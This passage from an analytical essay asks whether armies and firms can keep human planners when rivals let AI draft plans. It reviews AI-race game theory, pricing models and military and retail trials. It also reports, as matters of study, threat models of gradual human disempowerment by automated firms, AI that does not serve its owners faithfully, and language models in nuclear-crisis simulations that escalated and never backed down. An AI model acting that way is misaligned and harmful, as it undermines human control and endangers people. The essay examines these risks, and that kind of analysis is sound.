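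If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at the capability gap between the top two teams divided by e, again up to 1. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second-place team would have an incentive to drop its own precautions and overtake.

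With enmity at its maximum of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When µ is 10, ability matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk is far lower. More rivals usually increase the risk. But when ability matters a lot and teams know only their own, five teams are safer than two, because the best of five is less likely to be weak enough to cut corners.

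Knowing one another's capability also tends to raise the risk, because teams can then react to a close rival. Armstrong and colleagues find that this can partly reverse when enmity and µ are both low, so that publishing every team's capability is safer than having each team know only its own.

This helps to show which competitors can keep human drafters. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep only 30% of full safety, but if enmity falls to 0.3, it can keep all of it. A competitor with a comfortable lead over a mild rival is therefore free to be careful, unlike two evenly matched enemies who can see each other clearly.

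The model has one winner and one prize, so it fits a decisive war much better than a season of television sales. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but military campaigns move slowly enough that human drafting seldom delays them.

### When the slower firm gains

Unlike opposing armies, competing firms can both do well at once, at their customers' expense. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models two firms with similar products, one of which can change its price more often than the other. Although the model is about pricing, a firm that sets prices slowly against an automated rival is in much the same position as one that keeps human drafters when its rival does not.

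In their example, a firm's sales equal 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price, and its profit is price times sales. When the firms are equally fast, each charges 1, sells 1 and earns 1. Then one firm buys software that lets it reset its price halfway through each period, while the other must keep its opening price. The slow firm knows its rival will see that price and respond, so a price cut would win few customers. It charges 1.2, sells 0.9 and earns 1.08, while the fast firm charges 1.1, sells 1.1 and earns 1.21.

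The slow firm has lost customers and fallen behind its rival, but it still earns 8% more than when both were slow. If the fast firm can respond instantly, the slow one earns 1.125 and the fast one 1.5625. If the slow firm bought the same software, both firms would go back to charging 1 and earning 1. Brown and MacKay note that a fast firm facing a fast rival would pay up to 8% of its profits to become slow again. This model is even more favorable to the holdout than chicken, where the holdout would have preferred that nobody automate.

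The result holds only if customers see the products as partial substitutes, firms want to raise their prices when their rivals do, and speed is the software's only benefit. Brown and MacKay acknowledge that firms may all choose fast pricing if it helps them adapt to changing demand.

Lower costs can also reverse the result. In this example, demand is the same as before, both firms set prices at the same speed, and planning by hand adds 0.3 to the cost of each sale. If both firms use human planners, each charges 1.3 and earns 1. If both automate, each charges 1 and still earns 1, so the whole saving goes to customers. If only one automates, the prices happen to be 1.2 and 1.1 again, but the holdout now pays an extra 0.3 on each of its 0.9 sales. It earns 0.81, while the automated firm earns 1.21.

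Automating is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and if the software costs anything, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. The holdout's disadvantage in planning has cut its profit before fixed costs by 19%, which can close a firm with thin margins but leave one with wider margins profitable. If rent and other fixed costs come to 0.5, the holdout still makes 0.31. If they come to 0.9, a profit of 0.1 has become a loss of 0.09.

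Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, also let the fast firm commit to a pricing rule for many periods. In a new example, two equally fast firms each charge 1 and earn 0.75. In the extreme case, the fast firm's software charges 1.93 as long as the slow firm charges 2.15, and instantly undercuts any other price the slow firm might profit from trying. The slow firm goes along with this and earns 0.76, while its rival earns 1.21. The slow firm survives only because it is useful to its rival, which now has much more money to spend on a later fight.

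None of this suggests that an army can keep its human drafters, because two enemies have no customers they can both charge more, and one side's gain is mostly the other's loss.

### The selection arguments

The models so far assume that each competitor works out its best choice. Selection arguments don't require this. If organisations that automate grow and the others shrink, automation will spread even if most managers dislike it.

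In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen expects agent AIs, which act for themselves, to displace tool AIs, which give people information and leave them to act on it. This is partly because the human step becomes the bottleneck, as it does in a fast military decision cycle. Branwen also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to think.

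Branwen's best evidence is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program as a critic, to catch blunders. By the early 2000s players left most of the game to the programs and picked among the moves they suggested, which is machine drafting with human approval. From about 2007, Branwen reports, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse. Players now mostly prepare opening moves.

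In chess, humans went from drafters to bystanders in a couple of decades. But chess has fixed rules, both players see the entire board, and every game ends with a clear result, so players could measure when human help began to hurt. That is much harder for a general who fights one campaign, or a retailer whose good year may be due to the weather, so selection should be slower and less accurate in those settings.

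Branwen also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always choose not to act and then do whatever the tool would do. The proof is sound for one decision-maker facing a fixed problem, but it can fail against a rival who reacts. The slow firm, for example, earns more because everyone knows it cannot respond quickly. It would earn less if it gained the ability to respond quickly, even though it would be free not to use it.

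Some critics of Branwen's view think that tools and agents will specialise, with large models that only predict doing most of the reasoning. Humans might then still approve plans, but specialisation would not protect human drafters, because a tool that never acts can still write the plan.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes competitive selection across a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his "production web" story, companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The automated companies trade faster than people can follow, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live.

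Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which engineers are replaced before managers and another in which banks automate themselves, to show that the order hardly matters. Competitive pressure removes whichever slow step remains. On this view, a single holdout changes little because others take its place, and the remedy is to reduce the pressure on everyone. Critch does mention work showing that competition has sometimes raised standards and that its effects may differ across industries.

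In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a more general version of this worry, which they call "gradual disempowerment". They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without a sudden takeover by machines.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, questions how strong the selection pressure is. It says that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states would want to keep their power, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. It concludes that the convincing versions of the disempowerment story either require machines that don't serve their owners faithfully or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. It also argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so if faithful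 machines plan better, refusing to let them could be a serious mistake. *Also very rough response* replies that the disempowerment argument doesn't require unfaithful machines if "faithful" means doing what the developer wants and approves.

As the critics point out, an owner can let software draft every plan and still decide what to do with the profits, so losing human drafters does not have to mean losing human control. But approval also takes time, so competition can weaken that control too.

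The critical response also notes that these leaders face each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side keeps human drafters until the other automates, and then automates for good. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a leader who automates first gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. A leader therefore does at least as well by keeping human drafters if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Shops that compete every season could easily meet that condition, but two armies expecting one decisive battle could not. Cooperation also requires each side to notice when the other automates, and a finished plan seldom shows who wrote it.

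Keeping human drafters is harder when there are more competitors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the threat of disempowerment is more plausible in a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting the technology, because a few leaders could no longer settle the matter among themselves.

A holdout's prospects under selection also depend on whether keeping human drafters sets it back once or every year. An organisation that is 5% smaller than its rival but grows as fast can last indefinitely. If it instead loses 5% relative to its rival every year, it will be about 36% of its rival's size after twenty years. Critch's story assumes something like the second pattern, but neither Critch nor the critics measure it.

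### What can shelter a holdout

Market power is the simplest protection for human drafters. A firm with a patent, loyal customers or a local monopoly has profits to spare and can spend some of them on human planners, though its owners may prefer to keep the money. A large lead in weapons or troops can protect an army's human planners in the same way. In both cases the protection lasts only as long as the advantage, and an advantage that came partly from good planning may shrink once a rival plans better.

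A firm that keeps human drafters is also protected if customers see real differences between its products and its competitor's. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 example, a single number represents how easily buyers switch between the two firms, and when it is zero, neither firm's price affects the other's sales. A consultancy or an architect might also sell human drafting as part of the product, if clients will pay to know that a person thought the plan through. This probably wouldn't work for a shop that sells televisions, because hardly any of its customers care who chose its range.

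Liability can help competitors keep human drafters if automated plans sometimes fail badly and the automator has to pay for the damage. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, a machine's plan has a 2% chance in each round of causing a loss of 60. The expected loss is 1.2 per round, which cuts the lone automator's payoff from 4 to 2.8 and the payoff when both automate from 2 to 0.8. Keeping human drafters is then better whatever the rival does.

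But a firm worth only 30 can lose only 30, so its expected cost is 0.6 and it still does better by automating. Small, reckless firms can therefore put pressure on careful ones. Human planners also make costly mistakes, so the holdout's advantage is only that it avoids the extra risk from machines. Liability protects armies much less, because states seldom pay for the harm that their war plans cause. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

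Planning differently from rivals is worth little when few of them have automated and a good deal when nearly all have. If automated rivals use similar software, their plans may share the same blind spots. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when many AI agents share a weakness, one unusual situation can make them all fail together, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. A retailer whose buyers think differently may be the only one with stock when every automated rival has misjudged the season. An enemy that has studied a common planning model may be ready for the attacks that model tends to produce but unprepared for an unusual one planned by a human staff. Because this advantage grows as more rivals automate, the contest becomes more like a game of chicken, with room for some competitors to keep human drafters.

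A plan that differs from those of competitors is useful only if it is also reasonably good. An automated rival could also produce such plans by training its own model, using several models, or choosing at random among plans of similar quality. Human drafters keep this advantage only if their plans differ in ways that these methods don't easily reproduce. They can improve their chances by having a machine draft a plan and then looking for a better one that their opponents won't expect.

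## Experiments that set machine-drafted military plans against human ones

The models of competition are based on the assumption that machines draft plans faster or better than people do. The US military has been testing this for about 25 years, usually by giving the same problem to a human staff and a program and comparing the results.

### Nine officers grade CADET

An early and unusually careful experiment tested CADET, a program that expands a commander's concept into a detailed battle plan. Kott and colleagues interviewed planners while building the program. Some thought tactics was more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate it. Others expected a computer-aided plan to be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict.

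Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises and the plans human staffs had written for them. Each plan was a synchronisation matrix, a large table of what every part of the force does in each period. The CADET software then produced its own matrices from the same commanders' concepts. A retired officer reviewed them and changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries.

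Kott and colleagues made a disguised copy of each plan in case the judges favoured plans that looked human. They tidied the human plans until they looked machine-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to the ones CADET drafted. Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them on active duty, then each graded four plans for four different scenarios without knowing where the plans came from. They used a scale from 1 to 10, with 5 representing the typical quality of plans at the time.

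CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET made planning much faster "without loss of quality".

The data cannot support the second half of that conclusion. A lack of statistical significance means only that chance could easily have produced the difference. Nine judges graded four plans each, for a total of 36 gradings, or about 18 for each kind of plan. With so few gradings and so much disagreement, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 points worse for CADET's plans to about 1.1 points better. A loss of 1.5 points would be substantial, taking a typical plan from 5 to 3.5.

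Kott and colleagues would have needed about 250 gradings of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of half a point. Researchers who want to show that two things are equally good normally decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

The disguised copies show how noisy the grades were. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and about 5 after tidying, with the same content. Neat presentation, or luck, therefore affected the grades much more than whether a person or CADET had worked out the details.

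The time saving is more convincing. CADET ran for under two minutes and the officer spent about 20 minutes reviewing the result, or about 0.4 person-hours per plan. Kott and colleagues estimated that drafting a plan by hand took about 16 person-hours, 40 times as much. They had no records of the original sessions, so they relied on people who had seen similar exercises and remembered four or five officers working for three or four hours.

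In a race with an enemy, elapsed time matters more than person-hours. CADET was roughly 8 to 11 times faster in elapsed time. That figure excludes the time needed to enter the commander's concept, because Kott and colleagues expected the concept to arrive in digital form. If entering it took half an hour, CADET would be only about four times faster.

People wrote the concept in every case, so the grades compare only the detail. Nobody fought the battles, either.

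### Eight officers swap tools

An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth also tried CADET in a more realistic setting, as part of a suite of planning tools. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002), in *AI on the Battlefield*, describe a three-day experiment with eight majors and lieutenant colonels. After four hours of training, the officers split into two groups of four. One group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used the tools, and the next day they swapped roles for a similar scenario. (Kott and colleagues later wrote of two teams of eight, but the original report has eight officers in all.)

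Each group had to produce three courses of action and a detailed plan for the one it liked best. The officers devised the courses of action themselves and drew them on the computer, and the software expanded them. Rasch and colleagues judged that this could shorten the analysis by several hours. Drawing the concept on a computer may have taken as long as drawing it on paper, so the time savings came in the later steps.

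Both methods gave similar estimates of mission length and troop losses. Rasch and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for any of these results. There were only two rounds, and by the second, each group had got used to working together, while the officers new to the software had to remember training from two days before.

The officers using the tools changed only 10–15% of the entries in the machine's matrix, which Rasch and colleagues took to mean that the officers agreed with the rest. But the same officers had trouble understanding the matrix, even though its format was supposed to be familiar. Rasch and colleagues suggest that such a table may work well as shorthand for one's own thinking but poorly as an explanation of someone else's.

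That makes the low rate of changes hard to interpret, since an officer may leave a plan alone because they agree with it or because they can't follow it. The same finding also supports the worry that people understand a plan less well when they didn't draft it.

### A live enemy in a simulated city

In 2005 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a trial with an enemy who could react, which neither CADET trial had. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two-hour battles in a simulated city, with about 70 Blue infantry and five armoured vehicles against 60 Red guerrillas. Five experienced wargamers controlled Red and could use any tactics.

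Blue's commander had help from either a staff of four experts or a program called RAID, which predicted Red's moves over the next half-hour and recommended moves for Blue. The same commander played each scenario both ways, several days apart. Afterwards the Red players could not tell whether the staff or the software had helped Blue.

Blue scored higher with RAID than with the human staff in 11 of the 18 pairs of games. If RAID and the staff were equally good, Blue would still score higher with RAID in 11 or more pairs about 24% of the time. In the second set of nine pairs, Blue averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81% for this difference, below the usual 95%.

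RAID had a clearer advantage in prediction. The human staff's average error in predicting where enemy teams would go was twice RAID's. The staff and RAID identified mostly the same demoralised enemy teams, but RAID did so 10 to 15 minutes sooner.

The rules helped RAID because both sides knew the position, strength and movement of every unit, which real commanders never do. But the organisers paused the battle every 15 minutes for new advice, so a fast adviser gained less than it would in a real fight. Blue's commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations. This makes the scores a fairer measure of the program, but they show little about how well people and software work together. The trial gives some reason to think that a program could match a small expert staff against a thinking enemy, at least when both sides can see every unit.

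### The Air Force sprints

The largest recent comparisons come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events, software teams build planning tools and test them with military crews in Las Vegas. DASH 1, in April 2025, covered an early step, deciding which actions against a target are possible and permissible. The Air Force reported a sevenfold gain in speed, with no more mistakes than people made.

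In DASH 2, held that summer, human staff and software chose weapons and aircraft for a set of targets. The staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, told reporters that not all of the software's plans would work.

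The errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor that didn't account for cloud. An approver would need to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch that error.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive and describes the software as about as accurate as people. This is consistent with the general's remarks if the human crews made about as many errors as the software.

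Even with equal error rates, the software gives an approver many more errors to find. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm in the trial produced valid recommendations 70% of the time, although a single adjustment would reportedly have raised that to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 plans would be faulty. An officer who gave each plan ten seconds would need 50 minutes to read all 300, about three times as long as the human staff took to draft theirs. In practice, the software would probably rank the plans and the officer would read only the first few, so the ranking would determine which options the officer considered.

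DASH 3, in autumn 2025, came closest to the drafting a brigade staff does. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain produced whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, and protecting a drifting Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best system's options met that standard.

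This result appears to support machine drafting far more strongly than CADET's or RAID's. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had an hour, about 20 pages of briefing material, and unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Under pressure, some forgot or misremembered what they had read. The 48% therefore measures how crews did on unfamiliar problems, and an experienced staff doing its usual work should score higher. But real wars also produce unfamiliar problems, and a machine that doesn't forget the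 briefing has a real advantage.

The company behind the best system had prepared the briefing material for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The "under a minute" figure doesn't include that work. In a war, a person or another program would have to keep doing it as new reports arrived.

The 97% is also the best score among several tools, since six companies and one military team took part. If seven tools each produced viable plans 90% of the time, and judges graded 30 plans from each, luck alone would raise the top tool's score to about 97% on average. That effect is too small to explain a 49-point gap, so the best tool very probably beat these crews. But this compares the best machine with typical people, and neither account of the trial gives an average for the machines or a score for the best crew.

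DASH 3 did not fully test whether the new tools could handle weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2. The simulation couldn't represent weather properly, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus of the trial, but SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes another officer who calls it a key one.

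A viable plan is not necessarily a good one. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain viability in *The Machine Staff* as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. A slow, obvious attack might pass that test and still lose to a clever opponent.

A commander also needs only one good plan. If each human option has a 48% chance of being viable, independently of the others, a crew that offers three has an 86% chance of including at least one viable option. The commander still has to recognise it, and on average more than half the options won't be viable. With ten options from the best software, at least one is almost certainly viable, but there is about a 26% chance that at least one is faulty. An approver who has just seen nine sound plans may not check the tenth carefully.

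One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a foundation to build on. The machine seems to write a first draft that people still do a good deal of work on. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model.

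### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of those steps in a larger trial called MASH. One tool listed possible actions against a target, another matched weapons to them, and a third turned the matches into courses of action, adding the support each would need. The tools came from different companies, so the trial also tested whether they could exchange data, and they could.

The clearest result in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) comes from one officer, Captain Adam Sochia. A week earlier, his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the software, it could complete five or six in that time. The software may not account for all of the improvement, because the team had also had a week to practise and the developers had been sitting behind the crews making changes.

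Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis was still under way but early trends showed a large gain in speed, as in previous trials. Neither account includes a viability score to compare with DASH 3's 97% and 48%.

The Air Force held another DASH in July. According to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026), the tools recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. Henley says in the article that the researchers ran the same scenarios with and without the companies' software and measured both. That is the right kind of comparison, but the article gives no figures from it. The experiments have turned to game theory and to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, according to the article, and human judgment might matter more there.

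Most public information about these trials comes from Air Force public affairs staff and from interviews with the officers in charge, who want the programme to continue. The general who volunteered the faults in DASH 2 was one of those officers, so they do not hide every problem. But outsiders cannot check how the graders judged whether a plan was viable, or whether they knew who had written it.

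### Fourteen students against two

The Army's Command and General Staff College compared people and language models on mission analysis, the planning step before a staff develops courses of action. In the test, described in Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), 14 students did the analysis in the usual way, and two others built AI agents to do it. One agent did the general analysis, another studied the enemy and the terrain, and others combined the results and wrote the briefing.

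The human staff took about five hours. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents. That is about 70 person-hours for the staff and 4 for the pair. A staff that already had its agents set up might need only one hour.

The AI team's briefing scored 60% for equivalence to the human one, or 90% with the graphics-heavy slides excluded. The agents could describe the terrain and the enemy's likely positions in words but could not draw them on a map, and that section scored 30%. The briefing also lacked some risk assessments, which the experimenters blamed on incomplete instructions to the agents.

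These figures are hard to use because a score of 100% meant an exact match with the human product, so a better analysis would have lost marks for being different. The experimenters thought the AI team's problem statement and mission statement were clearer than the human staff's. They mention no independent or blind judges, and there was only one staff on each side. The agents used models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which came out in early 2025, so the missing maps may already be a smaller problem.

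The test supports a large saving in labour on written analysis, but it gives no direct evidence about courses of action because the exercise stopped before anyone had to draft one.

Other Army projects have automated more of the drafting, but without comparing the results with human plans. COA-GPT, a research program that uses generative AI to draft and compare courses of action, was part of a large Army exercise in California in July 2026. It aims to cut planning from days or hours to seconds (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026). Leaders can show the software what they want by drawing on a shared map, much as the officers in the brigade experiment drew their concepts on a computer. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes another Army tool for testing and generating courses of action during operations, and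 reports benefits and practical constraints from early experiments.

At a higher level of command, the Pentagon's Thunderforge project is meant to relieve staff officers who, according to Breaking Defense (2025), spend hundreds of hours gathering data from incompatible computer systems. A tool that saved most of those hours would be valuable even if people still wrote every plan.

### The risk of escalation

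The scores in these trials do not measure the risk that a plan will escalate a conflict. An airstrike with enough fuel, the right weapons and a good chance of hitting its target can still start a much larger war. Two simulations suggest how machines might add to that risk, although neither compared human and machine drafts of the same plan.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which people played out a future crisis in Asia between countries that widely used autonomous military systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

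The machines in that wargame took actions themselves. When a machine only drafts plans, someone has time to reconsider, but how much time depends on the approver. If officers under pressure cut a ten-minute check to two minutes, a crisis could move almost as quickly as it would with no check.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

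Human leaders did not play the same crises, so the simulation cannot show that people would have been more restrained. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas a planning tool proposes options that a commander can refuse. But if those options seldom include backing down, the commander may have to think of it quickly and without help. A staff could guard against this by requiring every set of options to include one that lowers the tension.

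### Human drafters with a machine critic

A force that wants to keep human drafters can still give them a machine critic. None of the trials above compared that arrangement with machine drafting and human approval, which would be the fair test for such a force. The tools in the brigade experiment were called the Integrated Course of Action Critiquing and Elaboration System, but Rasch and colleagues list critiquing programs among possible later additions.

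The closest thing to a test of a machine critic took place at the Army's staff college in November 2025. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal, describes how 32 officers in two groups spent three days writing courses of action for a large naval and air campaign in the Indo-Pacific. A language model then war-gamed these plans. Each turn, the officers entered their moves, and the model worked out the enemy's reaction, the losses on both sides and the remaining supplies.

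The two groups using AI completed a combined nine turns in under three hours, while teams doing the same work by hand completed no more than two. In the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply officers had missed. The groups with AI reportedly found 40% more risks and alternative branches than the others. However, the article, written by officers who ran or took part in the event, does not explain how these were counted.

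The officers also had to correct the critic. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, and its estimates of losses were sometimes too optimistic, so they spent a minute or so checking each turn and overruled the critic when necessary. Earlier versions of the critic had favoured their own side to an unacceptable degree. A force that used the same biased model to draft and test its plans might not discover the bias until the battle.

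In an April 2026 exercise against a live opposing force in Louisiana, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models to analyse its mission, process more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources, and help write orders, but people still drafted the courses of action. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. However, he thought AI could help test courses of action before meeting the enemy.

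Even so, Bell credits the software with a large gain in tempo. The brigade could send its first warning order within half an hour of receiving the division's plan, and its battalions had their defensive orders 72 hours early. They used the time to rehearse and build more obstacles, and their defence held. There was no comparison brigade, so it is impossible to say how much of this was due to the software. Bell's view of the models' limits may also soon be out of date.

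The Modern War Institute at West Point describes a similar division of labour. A brigade's officers talked through a defensive plan at a map for 20 minutes while a program transcribed them. Half an hour later, another AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the full order. People had already done most of the thinking by then, the twelfth hour of planning, and the tool drafted only the document.

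The table shows which arrangements each trial included and whether the plans had to survive a human opponent.

| Trial | Human drafts without AI | Human drafts, machine critic | Machine drafts at least part | Live opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADET grading | Yes | No | Yes, the detail | No |
| Brigade experiment | Yes | No | Yes, the detail | No |
| RAID | Yes | No | Yes, recommended moves | Yes |
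| DASH 3 | Yes | No | Yes | None reported |
| Staff college mission analysis | Yes | No | Yes, the analysis | No |
| Staff college wargame | Yes | Yes | No | No, software played the enemy |
| 101st Airborne exercise | No | None reported | Yes, the orders | Yes |

RAID is the only one of these experiments that compared human and machine planning against people who were trying to win, and it is two decades old. A modern version could give the same commander three kinds of support in turn: a human staff, a human staff with a machine critic, and a machine drafter whose plans the commander approves. The opponent would need to be able to hide, and the exercise would have to continue while the staff worked. If the human staff with a machine critic did about as well as the machine drafter, a force could keep its human drafters without falling behind, provided it was willing to automate much of the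 work around them.

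## Experiments on human and machine drafting inside firms

A firm can test a planning method by using it in some of its shops but not others and comparing the financial results. Researchers have done this with stock lists, forecasts, prices and advertisements, and AI companies have recently let software run whole businesses. Most of these trials compare ways of sharing the work between people and software, and few compare a complete human-drafted plan with a machine's.

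### Buyers who overruled the software

Some of the best evidence on profit comes from an American retailer of car parts. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a tool the company had built to identify slow-selling products to remove from its stores. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the tool forecast demand for each item in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The company's buyers could overrule the tool, and did so more than half the time, keeping products it would have dropped.

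The company wanted to know whether its buyers had useful information that the tool lacked. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, it followed the buyers' decisions in most stores but ignored them in a random sample of about 15% of the stores for each product. Random selection mattered because the buyers might otherwise have overruled the tool mainly in stores that were doing well anyway.

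The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it by more than 23% on products new to the market but reduced it on mature and declining products, which made up the great majority of the range.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did well with new products because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its replacement parts come from the original manufacturers through dealerships. Those manufacturers learn early which parts are selling, and buyers hear about it in conversation. The tool had no access to those conversations, and a new product has no sales history for it to learn from.

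The 5.77% comes from a trial that covered only products the tool had flagged for removal, so the effect on the whole chain's profit was probably smaller. The tool wrote the list of removals and the buyers struck items off it, so the trial shows what their vetoes cost the chain, but not how well they would have done by drafting the list themselves.

The results suggest that letting buyers overrule the tool only on new products would work better than either arrangement the company tested. The company would keep the 23% gain and avoid the losses on older products. Human drafters would then be worth more to a firm whose range changes quickly, such as a television shop that replaces much of its range every year or two, than to a car-parts chain, which sells mostly old products. Software that could question suppliers might reduce the buyers' advantage, but only if suppliers were as open with it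 as they are with a friend.

The researchers suggest that buyers might choose which products to carry while the algorithm decides which stores get them. The Army's CADET trials divided the work in much the same way, with officers writing the concept and the program working out the detail.

### Corrections to a forecast

Most buying and production plans start from a demand forecast, which a computer usually produces and a planner then adjusts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies to see whether the adjustments helped. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help the most, and small ones often made the forecast worse.

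An invented example shows why the size of an adjustment might matter. Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 1,000 units. A planner who knows about a coming promotion raises this to 1,500, and the shop sells 1,400. The planner is wrong by 100 units, but the computer would have been wrong by 400. The next month there is no promotion and the computer forecasts 1,000 again. The planner raises this to 1,020 because business feels good, and the shop sells 980, so the adjustment doubles the error from 20 to 40. People usually have a definite reason for a large change, but they may make a small one with little reason.

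Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. They attributed this to a general bias towards optimism. The car-parts buyers, who kept so many products that weren't worth stocking, may have had the same bias.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007) concluded in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that planners in the companies they studied adjusted their forecasts far too often. A firm could therefore keep human judgment but use it less often, by asking planners to leave small errors alone and to justify any upward adjustment.

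These results come from a time when the software was much weaker. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, the software typically used a simple method that projected a product's past sales forward. Planners could easily improve on its forecast when they knew about a promotion. A modern system may already have the promotion calendar, which leaves planners less to add.

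How a firm combines the two forecasts also matters. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024) reports research by Brau and colleagues on "integrative judgment learning", which combines planners' judgment with a learning algorithm. This method beat ordinary adjustment by planners in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field. It lets a firm keep using what its planners know, but their judgment becomes an input to the machine's draft.

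### Business plans and business advice

Language models can now automate plans that consist mostly of words. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, tested this with a European start-up accelerator, a programme that gives new companies money and advice. They randomly chose ten business plans from its applicants, five accepted and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem from each plan, and the model wrote the rest, which covered the solution, the market and how to reach customers.

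They then recruited 250 people with experience of investing in young companies. Each person rated ten plans, seeing either the human or the machine version of each, without being told which. The researchers had first used a language model to correct the grammar and spelling in the human plans, so that clumsy writing would not determine the ratings.

The machine's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher than the human plans, a small difference. The raters recommended accepting 57% of the human plans and were about five percentage points more likely to recommend the machine versions. The machine's plans did better than those of applicants the accelerator had rejected, but no better than those of applicants it had accepted.

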